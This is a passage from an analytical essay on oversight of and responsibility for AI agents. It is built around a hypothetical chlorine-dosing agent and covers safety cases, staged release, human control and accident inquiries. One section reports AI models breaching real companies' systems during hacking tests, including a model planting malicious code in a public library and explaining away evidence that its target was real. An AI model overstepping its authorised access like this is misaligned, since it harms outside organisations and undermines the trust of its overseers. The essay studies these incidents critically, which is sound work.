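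States could avoid some of these difficulties by requiring a licensed engineer's approval only before an AI system takes control of critical public works. A water engineer, for example, already knows how unsafe water harms people and which failures to look for, even if nobody can say exactly what every AI engineer should know. The engineer would still need help with the software. NSPE's code allows one engineer to coordinate and seal an entire project, provided that the qualified engineer who prepared each technical part signs and seals that part.

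At the waterworks, one licensed engineer at the software company could sign for the pump limits and another for the electrical work. It would be harder to find someone to sign for the AI model at the centre of the agent. The software company may have rented the model from a much larger AI company, where hundreds of people worked on it and none of them knows it will be dosing a town's water. If nobody will sign for the model, the chief engineer should seal the installation only if its other safeguards would keep the water safe when the model is wrong.

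## Justifying release without approval of each action

If the chief engineer lets the dosing agent work without approval of each change, the residents can fairly ask why. The engineer can't reply that the agent never makes mistakes, because it eventually will. But people rely on bridges and aircraft that occasionally fail, and engineers have had a long time to work out how much failure is acceptable and how to show that a system stays within that limit.

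### Setting a tolerance

Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system must be. To set one, people weigh the cost of a more reliable system against the value of having it, the harm its failures would do and who would suffer that harm. A bridge's tolerance level might require it to withstand 100 years of use, temperatures from −20 to 50 °C and vehicles of up to 5 tons.

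Once a safety standard is set, people can divide the responsibility for meeting it. For a bridge, the engineer has to build to the standard, a public inspector has to check the work, and drivers have to obey the posted limits. If a truck over the weight limit brings the bridge down, the driver is responsible. If the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector as well. An engineer who met the legal standard and could not have known it was too lax may be innocent, because setting the standard was a public duty. Nobody is to blame if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, since the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

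The dosing agent is more like another of their examples, the malaria drug mefloquine, than like a bridge. Mefloquine makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose the tolerance is one patient in 1,000. It takes figures for many patients, not a single hallucination, to show whether the drug is within that tolerance. Likewise, one bad dose of chlorine does not show that the agent is worse than the software company promised.

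Simpson and Müller write about autonomous weapons, for which they set two requirements. The weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. The second requirement is harder for the waterworks to meet. If the water would be safer still with an operator approving the three riskiest changes each day, then an agent that makes those changes without approval fails the requirement, no matter how much better it is than the operator.

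Taken literally, "technologically feasible" would demand every precaution at any price, and Simpson and Müller do not treat the bridge that way. British safety law has a more usable rule. Since a 1949 coal-mining case, an employer required to do what is "reasonably practicable" may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. By that standard, the utility could hardly refuse to spend a few thousand dollars on catching a change that might start an outbreak, but it could let slightly wasteful doses through.

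### Risk without consent

The residents did not choose the agent and have no other water supplier, whereas drivers choose to cross a bridge. Simpson and Müller illustrate the objection with characters from *The Wind in the Willows*. If only Toads have cars, then Rats, Badgers and Moles face a new danger that they never agreed to and gain nothing from. Whenever a car hits a pedestrian, it seems that somebody, usually a Toad, is to blame.

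The philosopher James Lenman makes the objection more precise. He holds that anyone who imposes a risk must aim precautions at the safety of each affected person, rather than only at a low total. The table shows four policies for a population of 20 million, each of whom starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. Lenman devised policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller added the other two.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
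|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller agree that this is objectionable, but reply that a good enough autonomous weapon would be like policy G, which raises nobody's risk and lowers some people's risk more than others'. They compare it to a dam above a valley that often floods. The villagers face a new danger, that the dam will burst, but they still benefit if their overall chance of drowning falls. Policy H would be fairer than G, so it would be wrong to choose G if H were available.

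This reply is good only if it is true of every group. Chlorine decays in the pipes, so homes at the far end of the network lose protection first when the agent lowers the dose. If the agent made the town safer on average but those homes less safe, it would be an instance of policy F. The chief engineer therefore needs a risk estimate for each district as well as for the whole town.

Even a resident who benefits might object to being part of a trial they never agreed to. The engineer Roland Schinzinger and the philosopher Mike Martin argued in their textbook that engineering is a form of social experiment and should require informed consent, as medical research does. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) accepts the comparison to an experiment but rejects the requirement of informed consent. It can be impossible to identify everyone a technology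 will affect. If each of them had to agree, one person could veto something that would benefit everyone else. And when there is little experience of operating a technology, the information a rational person would need to decide may not exist yet.

He proposes 16 conditions instead, which he derives from the principles behind codes of medical research. People must still be informed, but a democratically legitimate body gives approval on their behalf. Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own benefit, other conditions let those affected influence the experiment and withdraw from it, protect the vulnerable, and call for risks and benefits to be distributed fairly.

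The waterworks could meet most of these conditions. Before release, the agent could run alongside the operator without controlling the pumps, so that the utility could learn what it could without exposing anyone to risk. The utility could avoid a contract that made it hard to go back, and keep its operators practiced at controlling the pumps. The town council could vote on the plan after a public hearing. Withdrawal is harder for individual residents, who can buy bottled water to drink but still need tap water to wash. The nearest substitute is to give the council the power to end the trial for the whole town.

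How strictly such conditions apply should depend on how much experience there is with the technology. Van de Poel does not count a new bridge of a known design as experimental, but the textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* says that even a new bridge is experimental to some degree. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) links strictness to autonomy. It recommends that researchers test AI for schools gradually, first in small controlled trials and then in the field, and makes this a requirement from the fourth of six levels of automation, where the teacher starts handing oversight to the AI. At those levels, it says, researchers should also ask users about problems instead of waiting for reports, because the teacher sees less of what happens. A utility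 could likewise telephone households at the far end of the pipes to ask about problems.

### Judging more than one machine

An agent that is safe by itself may still be unsafe in its surroundings. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, complain that writers on self-driving cars concentrate on what a single car should do in an emergency. They imagine two self-driving cars from different makers, side by side in heavy traffic, one trying to leave the highway and the other to join it. Each may be well designed, but nobody has decided which should give way, and a person in one of them might suddenly take the wheel. In a busier scenario with cyclists and pedestrians, people who learn that the cars always stop might start walking out in front of them.

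Common standards, radio links between cars or central control of intersections might help. Borenstein and colleagues point out that each would bring problems, such as getting fierce competitors to cooperate, or keeping traffic moving when a flood knocks out the controller. They also ask whether railways, which have long carried large numbers of people in relative safety, might be a better investment than self-driving cars.

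Both points apply to the waterworks. Suppose ten utilities in a region run the same agent. An operator's mistake affects one town, but the ten copies of the agent share any flaw and may all make the same mistake in the same storm. Neighbouring towns often have connecting pipes so that one can supply the other in an emergency, but the pipes are little help if both plants fail on the same night. An analysis of a single plant would not reveal this risk.

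The waterworks' equivalent of the railway is the simple automatic controller, with its fixed formula. This controller might provide most of the agent's improvement over a tired night-shift operator, with far fewer unknowns. The chief engineer could miss this by comparing the agent only with the operator. Anyone justifying the agent should therefore explain what it does that the controller cannot, and whether that is worth the additional risk.

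Borenstein and colleagues rely on a set of rules written by computing professionals. One rule says that people can deploy a system responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to consider the social and technical systems around it. Borenstein and colleagues admit that this is daunting. One engineer cannot trace every effect of a dosing agent, but could reasonably list who else uses the same river, chemical supplier and software.

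### A safety case for the dosing agent

Engineers can combine these considerations in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

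The main claim at the waterworks might be that, on this river and with this version of the agent, no district is more likely to receive unsafe water than it was when an operator set the doses. Four further claims would support it:

1. The agent seldom chooses a harmful dose. The evidence is a record of its decisions in trials.
2. If it does choose one, a separate monitor stops the water from leaving the storage tank. The evidence is a series of tests with deliberately bad water.
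3. The operator can then correct the water by hand before the town's reserve runs out. The evidence is a set of timed drills.
4. The agent cannot change the monitor or the pump limits. The evidence is an inspection of the wiring and the software, along with attempts to break in.

Laying out the argument this way makes it easier to challenge. If a reviewer finds that the monitor and the agent use the same chlorine sensor, the second claim fails, because one faulty sensor could give both a wrong reading.

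Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the document as paperwork and missed serious dangers. The chief engineer could guard against this by paying somebody to look for flaws, and choosing somebody who does not want the agent to succeed.

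### Counting clean decisions

The claim that the agent seldom chooses a harmful dose needs a number, which can come from the 3/n rule for a clean test. The rule assumes that each decision has the same chance p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that n decisions in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The largest value of p that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time is the solution of

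(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives the 95% upper bound p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes the agent 1,000 days without a failure, and longer if any occur.

| Harmful decisions during the test | Decisions needed | Days at one plant | Days at ten plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 1,580 | 158 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 2,100 | 210 |

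An agent that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true rate of harmful decisions were one in 300,000, a third of the permitted rate, it would still have only a 37% chance of making 300,000 decisions without a harmful one.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. During a five-hour storm, the agent makes about 60 decisions about the same muddy river, and if it misunderstands storms, all 60 may be wrong. If there are 12 storms a year, a clean run of 1,000 days would include about 33, so the engineer could conclude only that the agent mishandles fewer than about 9% of storms. Testing at ten plants for 100 days would be faster, but if all ten are in the same region, the tests might cover the same three storms and no winter.

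The safety case shortens the long wait because it relies on the monitor as well as the agent. Suppose the agent makes a harmful decision at most once in 1,000 times, and the monitor misses at most one in 100 of those. Unsafe water would then leave the tank after at most one decision in 100,000. To have 95% confidence in each figure, the engineer would need 3,000 decisions from the agent, none of them harmful, which takes ten days, and 300 successful tests of the monitor. Confidence in both figures together would be about 90%.

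That calculation is valid only if the monitor catches the agent's real errors as reliably as it catches the ones in the tests. A storm that confuses the agent might also clog the monitor. Ten days of calm weather would not be enough to test for this, so the engineer would have to include recorded or simulated storms. Even so, the utility can learn much more by testing two separate safeguards for a few months than by watching the agent alone for nearly three years.

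### When the count no longer applies

A clean run is evidence only about the version of the agent that produced it. If the software company replaces the underlying AI model, the new version might make different decisions in any situation, so the count has to start again. An agent that gets a new model every 90 days makes only 27,000 decisions with each. A clean record over all 27,000 shows only that fewer than one in 9,000 is harmful, which would allow about 12 harmful changes a year. If the software company rents the model, it may not control when the model is replaced, because the supplier can retire old versions.

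As a partial shortcut, the software company could feed the plant's records to both versions and have an engineer examine every case in which they choose different doses. If the versions disagree in 900 of 300,000 recorded situations, and each takes three minutes to examine, the work takes 45 hours. But the records include only situations that arose under the old version, and they don't show how the water would have responded to the new version's doses.

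The count can become invalid even if the software stays the same. The town might start drawing water from a new well, or the utility might replace an experienced operator with one who has never run the plant by hand. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that a system can be reliable only for a given task when a particular user operates it. A safety case should therefore list the changes that would invalidate it. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that rules for AI agents should also specify who watches for gradual changes in behaviour after release, who may suspend an approval and what evidence would justify restoring it.

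Engineers have always had to retest a machine after changing it, but an AI model may change several times a year, while direct evidence of rare failures can take years to collect. The concern is therefore stronger for any agent judged safe mainly on its track record.

### Control without approving each action

A low failure rate does not show that anyone is in charge of the agent. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which some people insist that a human must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) defines the phrase without requiring such a decision. Its "tracking" condition requires that the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Its "tracing"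 condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

Tracking depends on what the system would do in different circumstances. Researchers once trained a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was mostly detecting snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. The dosing agent could have a similar fault. Suppose it keeps the chlorine high all winter, which the engineers want because the river carries more germs then. If the doses are high only because chlorine is cheap in winter, they will fall when the price goes up. The engineer can check by raising the price in a simulation and seeing whether the water stays safe.

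On this account, approval of each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. An agent that acts alone can meet both conditions, and an operator who accepts 300 proposals a day without understanding them adds very little control. The account gives less guidance on whose reasons the agent should track when the utility wants cheaper chemicals and the residents want better-tasting water. A system can also serve a bad purpose while under meaningful human control.

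*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for AI agents. In its example, an agent handles a research leader's email and turns down meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Approving each refusal would defeat the purpose of having the agent and might not reveal the pattern. Reviewing the totals afterwards would reveal it, but only once students had missed their meetings.

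Baum and colleagues therefore want the person in charge to exercise most of their control before the agent acts, by writing what they call a normative agenda. The agent works within it, and the person later examines what the agent did and revises the agenda. The table shows the agenda's four kinds of content, with invented entries for the waterworks.

| Content | Entry for the dosing agent |
|---|---|
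| Purposes | Keep the water safe first, and save money only after that |
| Limits of authority | Set pump rates within the caps, but do not order chemicals or change the caps |
| Considerations | Give homes at the far end of the pipes the same protection as homes near the plant |
| Triggers for calling a person | Two sensors disagree, or the river is muddier than in any test |

This is a more complete account of how to supervise an agent than approval of each action, and the triggers still allow for approval where it is most useful. Baum and colleagues require that the agent's behaviour change when the agenda does, and that its records be readable enough for a person to compare them with the agenda. If available technology cannot meet these requirements for a high-risk agent, they say, the right response is to postpone its use. They also hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for harm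 within the scope of their role, even if they did nothing wrong.

They admit that the documents could create an illusion of control. A utility could write an impressive agenda, hold a monthly meeting about it and never change a dose as a result. Their account also assumes that one person is in charge, and they do not extend it to institutions. At the waterworks, it would fit the chief engineer better than it would fit the utility.

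### What standards and laws require

Official guidance mostly takes the same approach, setting limits in advance and keeping approval for selected actions. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the professional association for electrical and computing engineers, describes a process in which a design team identifies the values of the people a system affects, turns those values into requirements, and records how the two are connected. A companion standard, IEEE 7001, defines measurable levels of transparency for different audiences, including accident investigators. These standards would help the software company discover that residents care about the taste of the water, or decide what the agent should record. But they don't set an acceptable rate of harmful doses, and a company could follow the process faithfully and still build an unsafe agent.

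The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access before release and to decide when a person must approve its actions, such as before irreversible or high-stakes ones. It also recommends a gradual rollout with continued monitoring. This advice is sensible for the waterworks and close to what a careful engineer would do anyway, but it is voluntary.

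Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which will be binding, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes close for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it. This suggests that the legislators chose not to require approval for other high-risk systems.

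Baum and colleagues argue that their kind of advance control is compatible with Article 14. That seems right as long as someone can also step in while the agent is running, because an agenda alone would not let anyone stop the pumps.

The requirement is not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027, for a list of sensitive uses that includes safety components in the water supply, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. A European utility could therefore switch on a dosing agent in December 2026 and have no duty under Article 14 for a year, although the moral reasons for overseeing the agent would be the same before and after the duty began.

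### Staged release in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that phases out a physician's advance approval of each prescription from an AI system. The system, made by the company Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the terms. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them, and after that checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

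The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on the rate of harmful prescriptions at each stage. If the physician finds none in the first 100, the rate is probably below 3%. If there are still none after 500, it is probably below 0.6%. These bounds assume that the physician notices every mistake, and they double to 6% and 1.2% if the physician catches only half. A rate of several per cent would be intolerable for drinking water, but it may be acceptable for a cream that a patient can stop using. The short list of treatments probably contributes more to safety than the number of patients does.

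Utah had already tried a similar approach with prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the company Doctronic automate routine renewals. The company limited the service to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Accounts of physician review in the first stage differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, they check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% of prescriptions after that.

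If 250 patients are spread evenly over 191 drugs, physicians will see most drugs only once or twice before the AI starts renewing them on its own. Good results with blood-pressure pills show little about antidepressants, so counting by drug class gives much better evidence.

The renewals also show that official approval may not settle whether a trial is legitimate. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. Utah approved another renewal pilot that month, with the company Legion Health. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI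 Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes this pilot's limits as tighter than Doctronic's: the AI handles only psychiatric medication for stable patients, and cannot change doses or renew controlled substances.

Utah's pilot comes much closer than a waterworks could to meeting van de Poel's condition about withdrawal, because a patient with acne can decline the AI and see a doctor. The waterworks would also need different stages, since the dosing agent makes 500 changes in less than two days, perhaps without any rain. The operator could instead approve every change until the agent had handled a set number of storms and at least one cold spell. After that, the operator could review changes within the hour, while the water was still in the tank, and later check only a sample along with everything that triggered a call. The chief engineer would have to decide beforehand how many mistakes would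 send the agent back to an earlier stage, because reaching the end of a stage should not be enough to pass it. A new model should return to the first stage unless the company can show that somebody has checked all the ways its decisions differ from the old model's.

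## Establishing who answers after an accident

Even a carefully released system can cause an accident, and someone then has to determine who is responsible. If learning machines leave nobody responsible, as Matthias argued, inquiries into serious accidents should repeatedly fail to find anyone responsible. By the end of 2026, enough accidents had occurred to test this prediction.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses of "responsible": causing a harm, having a role with tasks or duties, being legally liable and being morally responsible. The first is the easiest to meet, since a cause only has to be a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. If a chlorine sensor failed at the waterworks and people fell ill, the sensor would be a cause. A technician might have had the duty to replace it, the utility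 might be legally liable, and a manager who had cancelled the inspection to save money might be morally responsible. Porter and colleagues assume that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot be legally liable or morally responsible.

### Two crashes without machine learning

Boeing's 737 MAX is a useful comparison because the software at fault followed fixed rules. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with a program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On October 29, 2018, a badly calibrated sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading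 triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

People at Boeing had noticed the danger. According to a 2020 US House committee report, a company test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS malfunction. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017, after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

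Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the aircraft's design and certification, its maintenance and the crew's actions. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, and their American and French counterparts objected that the Ethiopians had said too little about the pilots. Boeing dismissed its chief executive and agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. The only person to stand trial was a former Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him of misleading the FAA.

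346 people died, investigators found serious faults at several organisations, and no individual went to prison. Many people had made bad decisions, but it was hard to convict any one of them because each had made only part of the decision. This is the problem of many hands, though people would probably have called it a responsibility gap if the program had used machine learning.

### A test car with an operator aboard

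On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, but kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous path, so it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. It could not classify someone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

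The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and waited another second before acting, because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on the operator instead. But the operator had been looking down at a phone for most of the last six seconds. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

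It was easy to foresee that someone might cross a road outside a crosswalk, and that a person watching a machine drive for hours might stop paying attention. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak safety culture, its poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight as contributing factors. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. The operator, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

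The operator was at fault, so this is not a pure case of a moral crumple zone. An attentive person would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision. But other people had decided to delay the braking, disable Volvo's system and remove the second crew member, and only the operator faced a criminal penalty. Those decisions put every pedestrian near every test car at risk, and the people who made them had much more time to think than the operator did.

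### A car with nobody at the wheel

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its designers intended the car to pull over after a minor crash, so it moved to the edge of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

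Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, thought an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. The designers could have foreseen that someone might be under a car after a crash without foreseeing this strange sequence of events. State regulators had approved the service and had allowed it to expand in August despite city officials' objections.

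Most of Cruise's trouble came from what it did next. Its staff played a video for officials without pointing out the dragging, and the company left the dragging out of its first report to the federal road safety regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the chief executive resigned, and nine other senior people lost their jobs. Cruise paid three fines totalling about $2.1 million, all for incomplete or false information. The press reported that it also paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. Months later, police had still not found the human driver.

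This is roughly the opposite of what the responsibility-gap argument would predict. With no operator in the car to blame, attention moved to the company and its managers within weeks, whereas in Tempe an individual took most of the blame. Two accidents are not enough to establish a pattern, and Cruise might have faced milder consequences if it had been candid. But even with no one at the controls, there were still people who had decided how the car should behave after a crash.

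### AI models that entered real companies' systems

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a more unusual kind of accident. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The model's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but there was one because of a configuration error. All the tests came from the same outside partner, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies as the firm Irregular. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run, without the safeguards that block hacking in Claude's public versions.

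The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, although replays suggest this was partly luck. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

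In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had revised that view, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way, by explaining away inconvenient evidence, and had pursued their task recklessly. For example, when investigators showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its own run one piece at a time, it judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, it had clearly done so only about 1% of the time.

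Nobody told the models to attack these organisations, so the incidents are closer than the car crashes to what Matthias had in mind. But human decisions were behind each part of them. Anthropic admits that either company could have checked every route to the internet and watched the tests as they ran. An open connection is an obvious hazard when a company tests how well a model can hack, even if nobody could have predicted which organisation the model would attack.

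One of the decisions was which version of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic trained one version partly on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for giving up honestly, and another without those tasks. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake "stemming from imperfect information". Identifiable people accepted a little less safety for a more convenient product, which is a familiar kind of engineering decision.

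A bad connection does not explain everything, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

Other developers had similar accidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

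Anthropic says it is fixing the problems "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits the company to act but does not settle how much of the fault was Irregular's, and it is the company's own account. METR, which evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees. That investigation depends on Anthropic's agreement, whereas the NTSB did not need Uber's agreement to investigate the crash in Tempe.

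### Missing, misplaced or contested

| Case | Who had approved what | Who took the blame | Who paid | Responsibility was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The FAA certified the aircraft, relying heavily on Boeing's staff | Mainly Boeing, though some blamed the pilots | Boeing | Contested between organisations |
| Tempe | Uber approved the software and a crew of one, and Arizona allowed the tests | The operator, in a criminal court | Uber, privately | Partly misplaced |
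| Cruise | State regulators approved the driverless service | Cruise and its managers | Cruise | Clear, though the fines were for misleading officials |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic ran the tests and Irregular built them | Anthropic faults its model, its training and both companies' checks | Not settled in public | Contested |

Somebody was responsible in each of these cases. Every inquiry found decisions that somebody could have made differently, and engineers in the field already worried about that kind of harm. The usual failure was that the consequences people faced did not match the decisions they had made. The operator in Tempe received a criminal sentence for a few seconds of inattention, while nobody at Boeing received one for years of decisions about MCAS.

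The cases only partly test Matthias's argument, because it assumes machines that keep learning in use, and none of these systems is known to have done so. They are better evidence against the broader belief that there is usually nobody to hold responsible when a machine chooses its own actions.

### Accidents that never reach an inquiry

These cases are not a fair sample of accidents, though. Investigators look hardest at crashes that kill people or embarrass large companies, and those crashes often have an identifiable fault. The companies could also afford to pay. If a small firm had made the dosing agent and gone bankrupt after an outbreak, the residents might have learned who was at fault but received no compensation.

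Some harms go unnoticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first automated pass picked out 9.2 million for another AI model to review. Without OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted the first search, all four incidents might have stayed unknown.

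Gradual harms are even less likely to lead to an inquiry. If the dosing agent made the water at the far end of the pipes slightly less safe, a few more people might have stomach trouble each month and blame something they ate, and there would be no specific place or date to investigate.

The sample is also biased against finding true gaps. A gap is possible only where everyone took proper care, and careful people cause fewer dramatic accidents. Four cases in which someone was careless therefore cannot show that gaps never occur, but they suggest that an inquiry into a serious accident should look for careless decisions before concluding that there were none.

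### Records an investigation needs

Investigators could reconstruct the last seconds in Tempe because the car had recorded what it detected and when. An AI agent needs an equivalent record of its inputs, its actions, its instructions and the exact version of the model. When several agents work together, the record must also show which agent gave each instruction. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but this duty has been postponed until at least December 2027.

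Ordinary logs are poor evidence in a dispute because they often do not prove who wrote an entry or whether somebody deleted one. In the British Post Office scandal, for example, more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices were convicted between 1999 and 2015, many because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. The system had bugs, and staff at Fujitsu, which built it, could alter branch accounts remotely.

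Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a record that would be harder to dispute. Every agent, machine and human supervisor signs each command with a digital key and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals the commands into a log that anyone can check for later changes. After an accident, it discards commands that never took effect and works out which of the rest made a difference. It tests the answer by replaying the events without those commands. It also checks whether anyone broke a duty, because causing harm does not always mean being at fault.

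Suppose the dosing agent and another agent that saves electricity both tell the chlorine pump to slow down, and either command alone would have made the water unsafe. Blocking one of them would have changed nothing, so a simple test of what would have happened otherwise clears both. Audita instead finds the smallest set of commands, X, that would have had to be different to prevent the harm. It sometimes also has to hold another set of events, W, fixed as they actually happened. Each command in X then gets the grade

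ρ = 1/(|X| + |W|)

X has two members here and W has none, so each command gets a grade of 1/2. If the water had become unsafe only because the agent chose a low dose and the monitor also failed to raise the alarm, changing either would have prevented the harm, so each would get a grade of 1. The grades are not shares of a fixed total, which avoids a mistake in the supposed proof that responsibility can run out.

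Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want a record that connects each model and tool to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. They measure that party's contribution, κ, as the difference between two probabilities:

κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, given the same events without that party's decisions)

If the software company's bad update raised the chance of unsafe water that night from 1% to 21%, its κ would be 0.20. The contribution counts only if a reasonably informed party in the same role would have foreseen the harm. This is a good rule because a company could not avoid responsibility by skipping tests. But Audita better handles the case of the two redundant commands. The harm there is certain with or without either command, so κ is 1 − 1 = 0 for both. All the responsibility would then pass to what Hu and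 colleagues call the institutional layer, which sets standards and monitors systems, even if both developers had been reckless.

Neither method is ready to settle a real dispute. Du and Chen report that Audita cut errors in assigning responsibility roughly threefold, but that result was for groups of AI models solving school mathematics problems. On a separate benchmark based on robot accidents, Audita correctly blamed nobody when nobody was at fault, whereas AI models that only read the logs always blamed someone. An inquiry that relied on such a model could wrongly blame an operator and damage their career.

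### What logs leave out

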